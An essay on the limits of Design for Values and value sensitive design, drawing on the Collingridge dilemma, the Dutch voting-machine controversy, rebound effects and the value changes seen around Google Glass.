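# The limits of Design for Values: late-surfacing moral problems, high costs and disrupted moral norms

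## How Design for Values is meant to work

Design for Values is an umbrella term for methods that build moral values such as privacy, safety and justice into a technology during its design. The best known is value sensitive design (VSD), which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed at the University of Washington. Others, such as privacy-by-design, focus on a single value. According to Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, all these methods differ from ordinary engineering in that designers address specifically moral values, start before problems appear, and continue throughout the design process.

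### Origins and the claim behind the method

VSD grew up in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Van de Poel dates its start to the 1980s, while *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) dates it to the mid 1990s. The later date fits the history in *ICT and Value Sensitive Design* (van den Hoven, 2007). In those years Friedman, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum and others showed that software can carry the biases and arbitrary assumptions of its makers. Legal scholars such as Lawrence Lessig observed that code had begun to regulate behaviour much as law does. Data protection officials in the Netherlands and Canada concluded that lawyers could never check every use of personal data by hand, and that software would have to do some of the checking.

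Van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, developed this into a programme of "front-loading ethics", which means doing the moral thinking while engineers are still deciding on architectures, standards and specifications. He and his Delft colleague Ibo van de Poel extended the idea beyond computing, and in 2015 they co-edited a handbook covering many values and fields of engineering. The approach is still in use. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) calls VSD arguably the most mature way of bringing human values into software engineering and credits it with leading to a standard from the engineering body IEEE. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) presents it as a way for communities to bring their values to the designers of fusion energy.

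Design for Values rests on the claim that a technology's features make some values easier to realise and others harder. Friedman, Kahn and Borning's 2006 chapter, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, gives the example of an online office calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail. It helps colleagues hold one another to account but makes privacy difficult, whatever its buyers intended.

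Van den Hoven takes a more striking case from the researchers Jenkins and McCauley. Software that maps streams has to "fill" the hollows in a landscape, because otherwise its algorithm cannot calculate which way the water flows. Many of those hollows are isolated wetlands, home to species that live in few other places. The filled wetlands do not appear on the map, so planners who rely on it do not know to protect them. The programmers were trying to solve a problem in hydrology and did not anticipate this.

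Critics object that a technology's use, not its design, determines which values it realises. Van de Poel accepts that people use things in ways no designer planned, but argues that the design still determines which actions are open to them. Friedman and her co-authors hold a similarly modest view, which they call interactional, that people shape technologies and technologies in turn shape what people can easily do. This is enough to support the method, because if design choices make privacy more or less likely, designers have a reason to think about privacy when making them.

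### Three kinds of investigation

VSD combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and designers go back and forth among them. In a conceptual investigation, they work out whom the technology will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, surveys, experiments or other social science methods. In a technical investigation, they examine how existing technical mechanisms help or hinder a value and how a new mechanism could support that value better.

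An early project on web browsers shows how the parts work together. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues wanted browsers to respect informed consent when handling cookies, the small files websites use to keep track of visitors. They began by analysing the concept of informed consent. They drew on the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, and arrived at five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement.

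They used these to examine how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed over the five years from 1995. The browsers had improved, letting users see and refuse more cookies. But in 1999 both still accepted every cookie by default, and neither showed users what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. So the team redesigned the open-source browser Mozilla. A new sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise, and clicking an entry opened a tool for managing it.

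Evaluations during the project then led the researchers to revise the concept. Users who face constant requests may stop paying attention and accept or refuse automatically, which defeats the purpose of the requests. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. An empirical finding had changed the working definition of a moral value, which is how the back-and-forth is meant to work. Friedman and colleagues describe the project as a proof of concept, and it was a favourable case, with one central value and plenty of existing thought about what that value requires.

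### Whose values, and which of them count

A Design for Values process typically starts with the stakeholders, both direct ones, who use the technology or its output, and indirect ones, who use neither but are still affected. Designers tend to forget the indirect stakeholders. For instance, designers of computerised medical records have often thought hard about hospitals, insurers, doctors and nurses but rather little about patients.

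This distinction mattered when Friedman, the psychologist Peter Kahn and their colleagues studied large screens that show office workers a live view of the plaza outside. The workers were the direct stakeholders, and the researchers hoped to improve their health, mood and creativity. The people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders, on camera without knowing it, so the team surveyed 750 of them and interviewed another 30 at length. More women than men voiced concern about the invasion of privacy, whether one person or millions would see the image. A study of the office workers alone would have missed this. Since almost anyone might count as an indirect stakeholder, Friedman and her co-authors suggest, as a rule of thumb, giving priority to people whom the technology affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat.

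The next step is value elicitation, the search for the values at stake. Designers find some of these values in laws, codes of conduct and studies of likely impacts. They find others through interviews, where asking "why?" is especially useful. For example, an elderly person may say that she would not mind a home camera that alerts her family when she has visitors, so long as it does not show who they are. When asked why, she may explain that she has a new friend whom she considers none of the family's business.

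Designers can also start from a ready-made list. Friedman and her co-authors offer thirteen values that often matter in information systems, from human welfare and privacy to courtesy and calmness, but acknowledge that the list is incomplete. Others prefer to draw the values from stakeholders alone. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argue in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that both approaches can miss important values. A list can omit a value that matters in a particular case, stakeholders can fail to put an important value into words, and designers may not have found all the stakeholders.

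Even if the elicitation goes perfectly and the designers know exactly what everyone cares about, they still do not know what they ought to design for. VSD's working definition of a value covers whatever is "important to people in their lives", with special attention to moral matters. The first half of that definition is broad enough to include discriminatory preferences, since some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender. As van de Poel points out, that does not make discrimination morally valuable, and a designer who built such a preference into a product would not have designed for a moral value.

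Designers using the method need to know what people have reason to value. In lecture slides on the website of KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel proposes as a rough test that a feature of a thing counts as a value if it gives us some reason, other things being equal, to respond to the thing favourably. A car's safety gives us such a reason, but its being red probably does not.

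The Delft Design for Values Institute's *What is Design for Values?* puts the same contrast in terms of two goals. A product has social acceptance if its stakeholders accept it, and moral acceptability if it respects the relevant moral values. The institute wants both, so it wants designers to scrutinise what stakeholders tell them. But *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020) lists among VSD's main problems that practitioners let stakeholders' values lead the design without asking whether people ought to hold them.

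Van de Poel does not want to leave this scrutiny to designers or their clients, and suggests that the participants deliberate together. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* notes that VSD is not tied to any single ethical theory. Philosophers dispute whether it needs one.

### From a value to a design requirement

Design for Values takes two steps to turn a value such as privacy into requirements an engineer can implement. The first, conceptualisation, defines what the value means, largely independently of the product. The second, specification, translates that meaning into norms and design requirements for a particular application, such as what data to store, for how long, and who may access it.

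Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026) observe in *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* that VSD as Friedman conceived it has no concrete procedure for the second step. Van de Poel proposed one in 2013, the values hierarchy. Values are at the top, in the middle are norms that specify what respecting those values involves in the particular setting, and design requirements are at the bottom.

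One of his own examples is housing for laying hens, which the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts from a lecture. The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements under that norm are measurable: at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area. Designers can also work up the hierarchy, asking what an existing requirement is for to recover norms and values that nobody had written down.

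An audience member at that lecture asked whether a person who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said his approach does not cover it. The hierarchy takes the thing to be designed as given.

Conceptualisation comes before any of this, and it can change everything that follows from it. Van de Poel's example is an e-health app, a phone app that handles its user's health data. He distinguishes three conceptions of privacy from the moral and legal literature. The first is secrecy, where a person has privacy to the extent that others do not know things about her. The second is control, where she has privacy if she decides what to share, with whom and for what purpose. European data protection law often expresses this idea as informed consent. The third is Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, where privacy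 depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the setting in which people share it. For example, most people think it is appropriate to tell a doctor about an illness but inappropriate for an employer to find out.

Each conception yields its own norm for the app, and each norm leads to different requirements.

| Conception of privacy | Norm for the app | Design requirements |
|---|---|---|
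| Secrecy | Others should not come to know a user's health information | Collect as little personal data as the main functions allow; store it anonymously if possible; delete it after some time |
| Control | Users, once informed, should decide who receives their data and why | Provide an interface for making and later revising these decisions; build a database structure that keeps track of them |
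| Contextual integrity | Health data should go only where the norms of the setting allow | Establish the norms for sharing before the design work; build them in; make the data streams open to regulation |

These requirements can conflict. The control app has to keep a lasting record of each user's choices about her data, which the secrecy app would ideally not hold. The control app also lets a user send her test results to her employer, whereas an app built around the norms of medical care might well block the transfer. The medical-norms app could pass the results to her doctor without asking her each time, which a strict believer in control would not accept. Three teams could build these three apps, and each could truthfully say it had designed for privacy.

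Nissenbaum describes a similar case in a hospital. Designers who have to protect privacy in a patient records system may restrict each data field to authorised staff. Someone who thinks of privacy as control might want a system that, by default, opens the record only to the patient. For such reasons, the Delft Design for Values Institute argued in its account of the lecture that the hierarchy should have a fourth level, for conceptualisation, between values and norms. This seems right, because a team using the three-level diagram can move from "privacy" to "authorised staff only" without noticing that it has made a choice.

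### Conflicts, prototypes and monitoring

Most products have to serve several values, and the requirements conflict. A lighter car uses less energy but leaves less room for airbags and anti-lock brakes, so sustainability conflicts with safety. Van de Poel describes four ways to respond. Designers can put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, as in cost-benefit analysis. They can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. They can return to the hierarchy and look for another adequate specification of one of the values that doesn't conflict with the rest. Or they can invent a design that avoids the conflict.

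Disagreement between people is different from conflict between values. Two groups may disagree about whether sustainability is relevant to the car, how much it weighs against safety, what it means, or what it requires of this particular car. In his lecture, van de Poel suggested using the hierarchy to locate such disagreements. If each group draws its own, everyone can see at which level they differ.

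VSD also has its own method for such cases, called value dams and flows. Designers first discard any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects to (the dams), then favour those that many like (the flows). Friedman and colleagues report a working threshold of about 7 to 10 per cent for a dam and call the right figure an open research question. In 2010, the computer security researcher Tamara Denning and her co-authors used the method with patients who had implanted cardiac devices. They showed the patients rough mock-ups of ways to secure the implants, including a bracelet bearing a password and a tattoo of the password visible only under ultraviolet light, and ruled out the approaches that patients found objectionable.

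Such a threshold measures social acceptance but cannot establish moral acceptability, since an injustice to 3 per cent of the patients would fall below it. Van de Poel thinks negotiation has a related weakness, because a compromise may reflect the wishes of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginal groups or future generations. He sees more promise in deliberation that aims at what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. People who disagree about the values or their ranking may still agree on a list of requirements.

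Designers then build prototypes and test whether they realise the intended values when people use them as planned, and what happens when people do not. Umbrello and van de Poel discuss an app that Germany's public health institute launched in April 2020 so that citizens could donate smartwatch data to help track COVID-19. Technical choices such as pseudonyms, local storage and automatic deletion can address some concerns about such apps. Other concerns are about how people will behave, which no one can predict from the source code. Dutch scientists warned, for example, that a contact-tracing app could give people a false sense of security, so that they kept less distance and health risks rose. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend trials of increasing size, much like those for new drugs, and think that releasing the app directly, as the emergency encouraged, may have been unwise.

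Testing is the least developed part of the method. Van de Poel concedes that there are currently no good ways to validate that a design embeds the values its makers intended. He also knows of few good cases in which designers pursued several values throughout a project and someone then systematically evaluated the result. The process is meant to end with monitoring after release, because some consequences appear only in use.

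### Three conditions

Design for Values can work only if designers can see the moral problems while the design can still be changed. Van den Hoven wants ethics applied "preferably before it is too late", and Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, note that in VSD, designers specify the intended values at the earliest point of project planning. Interviews and scenarios at that stage can reveal only concerns that someone already has or manages to imagine.

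Designers also need the resources to specify values for each application. They can use the same conception of privacy as control for a health app and a car, but they have to work out new requirements for each product, with its own stakeholders, interviews, norms and prototypes. They also need people who can translate values into requirements, which *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* describes as interdisciplinary work that relies on expert opinion.

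Design for Values also requires moral norms that are settled enough for designers to derive requirements from them. The third version of the e-health app is the clearest example. Its designers have to specify who may receive a patient's data, and they cannot work that out from the value of privacy alone, so they have to rely on what people already expect of doctors, employers and one another.

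## Why moral problems surface when a design is hard to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British researcher in science and technology studies, gave the best-known explanation of why people so often notice a technology's harms too late. His argument, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that people can control a technology early in its life but do not yet know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow".

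Advocates of Design for Values know this dilemma well. *Relevance of Design for Values*, a page from a TU Delft online course, says early technology assessment ran into it when trying to predict a technology's effects so that governments could judge the technology before adopting it. The course presents Design for Values as the more proactive approach. Starting early helps with control, but the earlier designers consider moral questions, the less anyone knows about what the technology will do.

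### The dilemma as an argument

The dilemma has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can know a technology's harmful social effects until many people use it.
2. Once many people use a technology it is locked in, meaning that it is costly and slow to change.
3. So by the time anyone knows which effects to prevent, changing the technology to prevent them is costly and slow.

The dilemma arises only when harms are hard to foresee and the product becomes hard to change. If designers can foresee a harm, they can prevent it early, and if a product stays easy to change, they can correct harms as they appear. Collingridge himself did not think the situation hopeless. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that he proposed a series of ways to keep technology controllable, which researchers who cite the dilemma often neglect.

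### What locks a design in

Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. Sunk cost is one thing that raises it. The owner of a power station pays for most of it before it produces any electricity. Replacing the station means paying a second time, and whoever approved the first one has to explain the write-off, although economists would rightly say that money already spent is no reason to keep going. For this reason, when nobody knows the control cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs.

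Standards also make a design hard to change. When manufacturers, testing laboratories and regulators all work to the same specification, a company that changes its product may lose its certificate or find that the product no longer works with everyone else's. Organisations also train staff for a technology, build infrastructure for it and close down whatever it replaced, and all of this may have to change along with the design. Collingridge thought that large, capital-intensive projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure were especially hard to correct, and his cases included nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

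Habits can also make a mistaken decision look correct. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in electricity planning. Planners who fear shortages assume that demand will grow quickly, and they build power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it. Demand then grows as forecast, and further expansion looks safer than investing in efficiency or in smaller, decentralised sources.

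Finally, once a technology is widely used, some people's income or reputation depends on it. Collingridge worried in particular about experts, who often work for the organisations promoting the technology. These interests can delay knowledge of the technology's effects as well as control over it. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings determined a "safe" exposure limit that was wrong.

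### Three reasons why a problem surfaces late

Some effects were foreseeable, but the people in charge ignored them. With other effects, people knew that they were possible but had no idea how probable they were. And some effects nobody had thought of. (The values themselves can also change after release, which is a different problem.)

Designers fail to apply Design for Values only when they ignore a foreseeable effect, for example because they never spoke to the indirect stakeholders or never read the published research. A team that lists a possible harm but cannot estimate its probability has applied the method correctly. So has a team that misses a harm which no interview, scenario or literature search would have revealed. In practice these cases can be difficult to tell apart, because a team that did not think of a harm may not have tried to, and almost any harm looks foreseeable once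 it has happened.

Suppose, for illustration, that a protection costs 1 unit to build in during design and 20 units to add after release. If *p* is the probability that the harm occurs and forces the late repair, leaving the protection out has an expected cost of 20*p*. Building it in therefore costs less on average when *p* is greater than 5 per cent. Waiting has an expected cost of 2 units when *p* is 10 per cent, twice the cost of building the protection in, compared with 0.4 units when *p* is 2 per cent.

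In general, the threshold is the early cost divided by the late cost. Counting what people suffer before the repair lowers it further. If that suffering is as bad as a loss of 30 units, the threshold is 2 per cent. This is a good argument for addressing ethics early in the design, because it justifies protection even against fairly improbable harms.

However, designers can use the rule only if they have some idea of *p*. If they can say only that it is between 1 and 20 per cent, the expected cost of waiting is between 0.2 and 4 units, which does not tell them whether to wait. They could assign every uncertain harm a probability of 50 per cent, but then every harm that anyone can name passes the 5 per cent threshold, and a team that lists a hundred harms has to pay for a hundred protections. A harm that is not on the list cannot enter the calculation at all, because designers cannot estimate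 its probability or the cost of protecting against it. The most they can do about such a harm in advance is keep the product easy to alter.

### The Dutch voting machines

In his lecture slides, van de Poel begins the case for Design for Values with the voting computers that a Dutch judge barred in 2007. The computers did not guarantee the secrecy of the vote, and nobody could independently check the count. *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) gives the fullest history. Jacobs, a professor of computer security, served on one of the official inquiries.

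The Dutch government began actively promoting electronic voting machines in 1994. Municipalities liked them because they gave fast results and required fewer polling stations. According to Jacobs and Pieters, the main concern at the time was whether people, especially the elderly, would find the machines easy to use, and few people asked how the votes were counted. The National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation, reports in *Electronic Voting Project Management in the Netherlands* that the interior ministry had set no legal requirements during the initial design.

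The detailed rules that the ministry eventually issued in 1997 required machines to store votes without revealing who had cast them. But the rules did not mention recounts or cover the moment when a voter makes a choice on the screen. By March 2006, 97.7 per cent of municipalities were using voting machines, according to the Election Process Advisory Commission's *Voting with confidence* (2007). Most had machines from Nedap. Another 35 municipalities, including Amsterdam, used touch-screen machines from Sdu, the former state printer, according to Computable's *SP intrekken stemcomputervergunning terecht* (2006).

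The machines kept no paper record, so if someone asked for a recount, officials could only print the same total again. The screens also gave off radiation, as all electronic equipment does, and a person nearby with the right receiver could work out what a voter was looking at. The Dutch researcher Wim van Eck had already published a demonstration of this in 1985, and NATO had secret standards for shielding equipment against it.

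In the summer of 2006 Rop Gonggrijp founded a pressure group called "We don't trust voting computers" and took apart some Nedap voting machines. On 4 October, seven weeks before a general election, national television broadcast the results. The group had shown that it could make a machine play chess, and that an attacker could swap the program chips to make a machine miscount without anyone noticing. An attacker could also pick up signals from the machine's display.

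Some of the problems turned out to be much easier to repair than others:

| Problem | Attempted repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A special character in one party's name changed the Nedap display's signal, which made votes for that party easy to detect | Stop using special characters | The remaining signal was fairly weak |
| Anyone with access could swap the program chips | Chips that nobody can reprogram, and seals on every machine | Ready for the November 2006 election, but still no way to check the count |
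| Strong radiation from the Sdu touch screens | New shielding foil, smaller letters, red and green backgrounds | Colour-blind voters could not read the screen, and the machines failed a later test |
| No independent check of the count | Replace the machines with printers that produce a paper ballot | The cabinet rejected the printers in May 2008 |

The minister suspended approval of the Sdu machines three weeks before the election, after the intelligence service found that someone outside a polling station might be able to reconstruct everything on the screen. The suspension covered almost 1,200 machines, by Computable's count, and affected about a tenth of voters. Some districts received spare Nedap machines and others went back to paper ballots.

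Two official inquiries followed. According to NDI's *Netherlands* (2013), the first found that the ministry lacked technical knowledge, depended too heavily on its suppliers and ignored warnings, including a critical 2004 Irish report on Nedap's machines. The second, by the Election Process Advisory Commission, concluded on 27 September 2007 that nobody could adequately verify what the machines did.

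On the same day the state secretary for the interior announced that she would withdraw the 1997 rules, which her ministry had spent months trying to amend. In a letter to parliament, the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2007), she explained that amending them had proved unworkable, partly because the new requirements would also apply to how manufacturers developed the machines. Manufacturers could not change how they had developed machines that were already finished. NDI reports that a district court decertified all the Nedap machines on 1 October. The rules lapsed on 21 October.

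The commission had recommended replacing the machines with a "ballot printer" that would print the voter's choice. The voter would check the paper and put it in a box, and a separate machine would count the papers. This would have solved the verification problem, but the printer still had a screen, which gave off radiation. The commission estimated that the hardware would cost about €60.9 million, excluding shielding and custom software, and assumed that shielding would at least double the price of equipment.

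Experts told the commission that designers have to take radiation into account from the start. Beukers, Korsten and colleagues (2008) consulted more than 30 suppliers for the ministry in *Marktconsultatie nieuwe wijze van stemmen in het stemlokaal*, although only a few commented on radiation. The report put the cost of adding protection to existing equipment at three to four times as much. If that is the ratio of late to early cost, early protection pays only when the probability of harm exceeds 25 to 33 per cent, well above the 5 per cent in the made-up example.

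But even designing protection into the printer from the start did not solve the problem. A shielded prototype weighed almost 100 kilograms. Officials would have had to test every printer individually at least every two years, and again whenever someone dropped it or replaced a part. They would also have had to restrict polling stations in ways that conflict with keeping elections open to everyone. In the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2008), the cabinet concluded that these measures would still not guarantee secrecy, and made paper ballots the standing method.

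This makes the case weaker evidence for early design than it first appears. Designers who had thought hard about ballot secrecy in the 1980s could have provided for a recount. But they might not have found an affordable way to stop the radiation, and the right conclusion might have been to stay with paper.

The Dutch case also fits Collingridge's second premise only in part. Repair was expensive and failed, but getting rid of the machines was fairly quick and cheap. A little over a year passed between the television programme and the end of the approval rules. A budget paper of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, gives a provisional figure of €4.44 million to compensate municipalities for the remaining book value of their Nedap machines. Nedap wrote off €2 million, according to a 2009 interview published by VEB, the Dutch shareholders' association. The country could abandon the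 machines because it could still vote on paper. Going back had disadvantages, since manual counting is slow and prone to error, and people with impaired sight cannot use a paper ballot without help, whereas some of the machines had audio.

All three reasons for lateness may have applied here. The radiation was foreseeable, but the ministry's rules did not cover it. Even after the suspension, people still disagreed about how likely eavesdropping on election day was. Probably nobody had considered how a special character in a party's name would affect the display's signal. That last problem was the easiest to fix, while every attempt to fix the radiation problem, which had been public since 1985, failed. How late people discover a problem is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to fix.

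### When a design succeeds and the benefit disappears

The rebound effect, van de Poel's example of an unintended consequence, can occur even when a product works as its designers intended and has no defects like those in the voting machines. A product that uses less energy is cheaper to run, so people may use it more. Suppose a new lamp uses half as much electricity per hour as the old one. If its owners leave it on 40 per cent longer than before, they save 30 per cent of the electricity instead of 50. If they leave it on twice as long, they save nothing.

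The effect is well known, so designers can put it on their list. But they usually cannot know how large it will be for their own product, because that depends on what people do once their bills fall. Designers will not learn much from a prototype trial if the participants do not pay for their own electricity, or if the trial ends before their habits change.

Van de Poel suggests either a redesign or complementary measures. An automatic off-switch might help with the lamp, but making the lamp more expensive to run would defeat its purpose. The obvious complementary measure, a higher electricity price, is outside a lamp designer's control.

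### How well the premises hold up

Collingridge's first premise is false if taken literally, because people can predict many effects of a technology before it comes into wide use. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, distinguishes between understanding a new technology and understanding its risks. It points out that even disruptive innovation does not change the chemical elements, so engineers may know little about how a new industrial process will develop and still know what its fuel emits and where the emissions will go.

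The same article gives evidence against a strong version of the second premise. Regulators allowed millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they did anything about the exhaust. But as traffic grew, the argument for controls became easier to win, and engineers showed that cleaner cars were feasible at moderate cost. Control does arrive, then, though often late. The article counts this as success only if the environment has not suffered irreversible damage in the meantime.

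These successes offer only limited reassurance about Design for Values as a whole, because they are mostly in health, safety and pollution. The article's hard cases include risks that depend strongly on how people, societies and governments respond to an innovation, and many of the moral problems that concern designers are of this kind. A pollutant has the same chemistry whoever releases it, but whether a camera in a public square violates anyone's privacy depends on who is watching and what they do with the pictures.

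Software seems to be the clearest exception to lock-in, because a company can send an update to all its users at once. But companies don't always make changes that are technically easy, as with the browsers that went on accepting every cookie by default. An update also cannot undo everything that earlier versions did. For example, an update that stops an app from collecting health data does not retrieve the data the app has already passed on.

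The Nedap machines' software was very easy to change, which was the security problem. The minister's solution, chips that nobody could reprogram, made the machines harder to tamper with but also harder to correct.

Other critics, as Genus and Stirling report, object that Collingridge treated technology and society as separate and offered too simple a choice between intervening early and late. They argue that researchers from several disciplines can work out what a technology is for while it is still developing. Collingridge answered in 1985 that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional aspects.

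Genus and Stirling's own criticism seems more serious. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but he did not explain how to decide who they are, or how they could influence a decision against more powerful interests. In the Netherlands, one institute, TNO, tested the voting machines and was the only outside body with access to their source code. Its reports were secret. Citizens who requested the code under freedom of information law were refused because it was the manufacturer's intellectual property. Van Eck's demonstration had been public for twelve years when the ministry issued its 1997 rules, so a lack of knowledge cannot fully explain what the rules left out.

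## How values change after a technology is in use

Even if designers foresee every effect of a product, people might later reject it because they can change the standards by which they judge those effects. The designers of battery cages, for example, knew how much room each hen would have because they worked to a fixed figure. The cages had no unexpected effects, but the European Union (EU) still outlawed them.

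Van de Poel (2018) noted in *Design for value change* that VSD researchers had paid little attention to the possibility that values change after a technology is in use. Designers tend to settle the relevant values and their meaning at one point in the process. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) object in *Value Change and Technological Design* that this treats values as static.

Value change differs from value conflict, in which one design cannot fully realise two values at the same time, as with energy use and safety in the lighter car. Value change happens over time and can create a conflict or alter the terms of an existing one. For example, people who come to care more about energy will accept a different compromise. Alleblas, Melnyk and van de Poel (2024), in *Introduction to Topical Collection*, describe "temporal value conflicts" in energy systems, which last for generations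 and may obstruct goals that nobody holds yet.

How much this matters depends on whether values change faster than products wear out. Social scientists disagree about that, and *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) reviews the main positions. Geert Hofstede, who compared national cultures, thought cultural values typically take 50 to 100 years to change unless there is an extreme external event. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought people form their values mainly before adulthood, so a society's values change as one generation replaces another. If they are right, value change is a problem for builders of long-lived technologies such as power stations, but makers of short-lived products such as phone apps can ignore it.

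Other researchers have found faster changes in values, for instance after terrorist attacks and during the financial crisis. Some of these changes may not last. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health and safety became more important relative to privacy, democracy and economic welfare, but van de Poel and Kudina (2022) report in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* that this shift later partly reversed.

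### Five types of value change

Van de Poel distinguishes five types of value change that matter for design. The examples are those of van der Weij and colleagues:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability, which designers of energy technologies did not always consider |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Health, once studies found that wind-turbine noise could harm people living nearby |
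| Priorities shift | Car designers first concentrated on drivers and passengers, then gave more weight to pedestrians and cyclists |
| The meaning of a value changes | Privacy, which people once understood more in terms of space and now usually understand in terms of data |
| The specification of a value changes | Animal welfare in henhouses, after the EU outlawed battery cages |

The boundaries between the types are not sharp. Van der Weij and colleagues accept that the car example could also be a change of specification, if "safety" came to include the safety of bystanders. They say that the cage ban doesn't necessarily mean that people cared more about animal welfare or understood it differently. It doesn't, but people may well have come to care more about hens relative to cheap eggs, which would have led to the same law. The difference matters to a henhouse designer. If only the specification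 changed, she can look up the new figures and build to them, but if priorities are shifting, she should expect the figures to change again.

Some psychologists would reject the idea of a new value. According to Shalom Schwartz's influential theory, people everywhere share ten basic values, which can gain or lose importance but never increase in number. Under this theory, the rise of sustainability is a change in how people rank those values.

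Not all of the examples show that foresight is insufficient. Objecting to a wind turbine whose noise makes the neighbours ill requires no new moral standard, because people already valued health and only lacked the information. A designer with a perfect forecast would have taken the noise into account from the start, so this is another case of an effect that people discovered late.

De Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin (2021), in *Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies*, give a similar example. The designers of the first steamboats were not very aware that boilers were dangerous, and safety became a prime concern after several exploded.

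It was never a secret that cars could kill pedestrians, or how hens lived in battery cages, so a forecast of these effects would have told the designers nothing new. They would have needed to predict how people would come to view the effects, or to have better moral judgement themselves.

New information about a technology's effects sometimes leads people to change what they mean by a value such as safety. Refrigerator makers once took "safe" to mean "without a flammable coolant", so they preferred CFCs. After the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer and the ban on CFCs, they became interested in flammable coolants again. Refrigerators now use far less coolant than they did in the 1930s, and engineers came to define safety as a low risk of explosion.

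### Google Glass

In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) tried to observe a value changing while Google Glass was still new. Google introduced Glass in 2013 as a pair of internet-connected glasses that had a camera and overlaid digital information on what the wearer saw. The company paid a good deal of attention to privacy, which it understood as users' control over their own data.

Kudina and Verbeek examined online discussions of Glass to see how people used the idea of privacy, and in particular what new meanings they gave it. This qualitative method can show which meanings people gave to privacy but not how common each was in the wider public.

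People around a wearer could not see whether the camera was on, and they became suspicious in cinemas, in gym locker rooms and on dates. Defining privacy as control over information did not help them much, since they had no control. In van de Poel and Kudina's summary of the findings, people began to describe privacy in more social terms. Some were concerned about civil inattention, the courtesy of leaving strangers alone in public. Others worried about how they could shape their own identity, or that the line between remembering and forgetting was blurring.

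Van der Weij and colleagues point out that people felt Glass was intrusive even when it collected no information. Someone may feel uncomfortable at dinner opposite a person wearing it, even though it is not recording. A designer who thinks of privacy only in terms of data cannot describe this complaint or fix it, because encrypting the data or storing none would not make the dinner less awkward.

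Value change makes the Collingridge dilemma worse. By the time a technology is widespread, people may have adapted their values to it and no longer notice what they would once have objected to. Kudina and Verbeek propose to avoid both the early and late horns of the dilemma by studying a technology when it has reached some people but not most. They call this the study of "morality in the making" and say it permits a "modest and empirically informed form of anticipation".

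The Glass case only partly supports this claim, because much of what went wrong has a simpler explanation than value change. Google considered the wearer's privacy, but the complaints came from other people. These people are indirect stakeholders, whom designers using VSD are already expected to consult, as Friedman's team did in its plaza study.

The spatial idea of privacy was also old. Van der Weij and colleagues say that people used to think of privacy as having "a room for one's own". A careful conceptual investigation might have identified this meaning before anyone built a prototype. The discussions added evidence that it still mattered to people, and that it mattered for this device.

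The approach also needs a technology that companies can release in small numbers and whose effects people notice. Glass met both conditions, since it was a consumer gadget that people wore on their faces. But a company cannot release a trial version of a power station to a few users, and Dutch voters could not feel the radiation from the screen in front of them. Even with Glass, the reactions arrived only after the company had built the device. They could still influence the next version, or the decision whether to sell it widely, but not the original idea.

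Online comments record first reactions, so they cannot show whether people would have grown used to Glass or whether that would have been good. Glass never came into general use, so nobody can check what the comments seemed to predict. Kudina and Verbeek's contribution is therefore modest. They have found a useful time to listen to the public about some consumer products, but builders of infrastructure still face the dilemma much as before.

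### Values as tools

Van de Poel and Kudina draw on the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey to explain why a device like Glass would change what privacy means. On their account, values are tools that people have made from earlier experience and to some extent share, rather than eternal truths. Values help people notice what is morally at stake in a situation, judge it, think of a response, tell whether the response has worked, and justify their choice to others.

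Change begins with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which something feels wrong but nobody can yet say what the problem is. People then try out their existing values as hypotheses. If these don't fit, people reinterpret them or occasionally come up with a new one. On this view, a technology changes values indirectly, by putting people into situations their existing values were not made for, and people change the values as they work out what to do.

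Van de Poel and Kudina give the example of two siblings, Jane and Bob, who have four slices of bread for lunch. Jane is very hungry and would like all four, but she also believes in sharing. She concludes that she may take three, because Bob is less hungry and one slice would satisfy her if she were in his position. Van de Poel and Kudina call this value dynamism, because Jane has reinterpreted justice for this lunch only.

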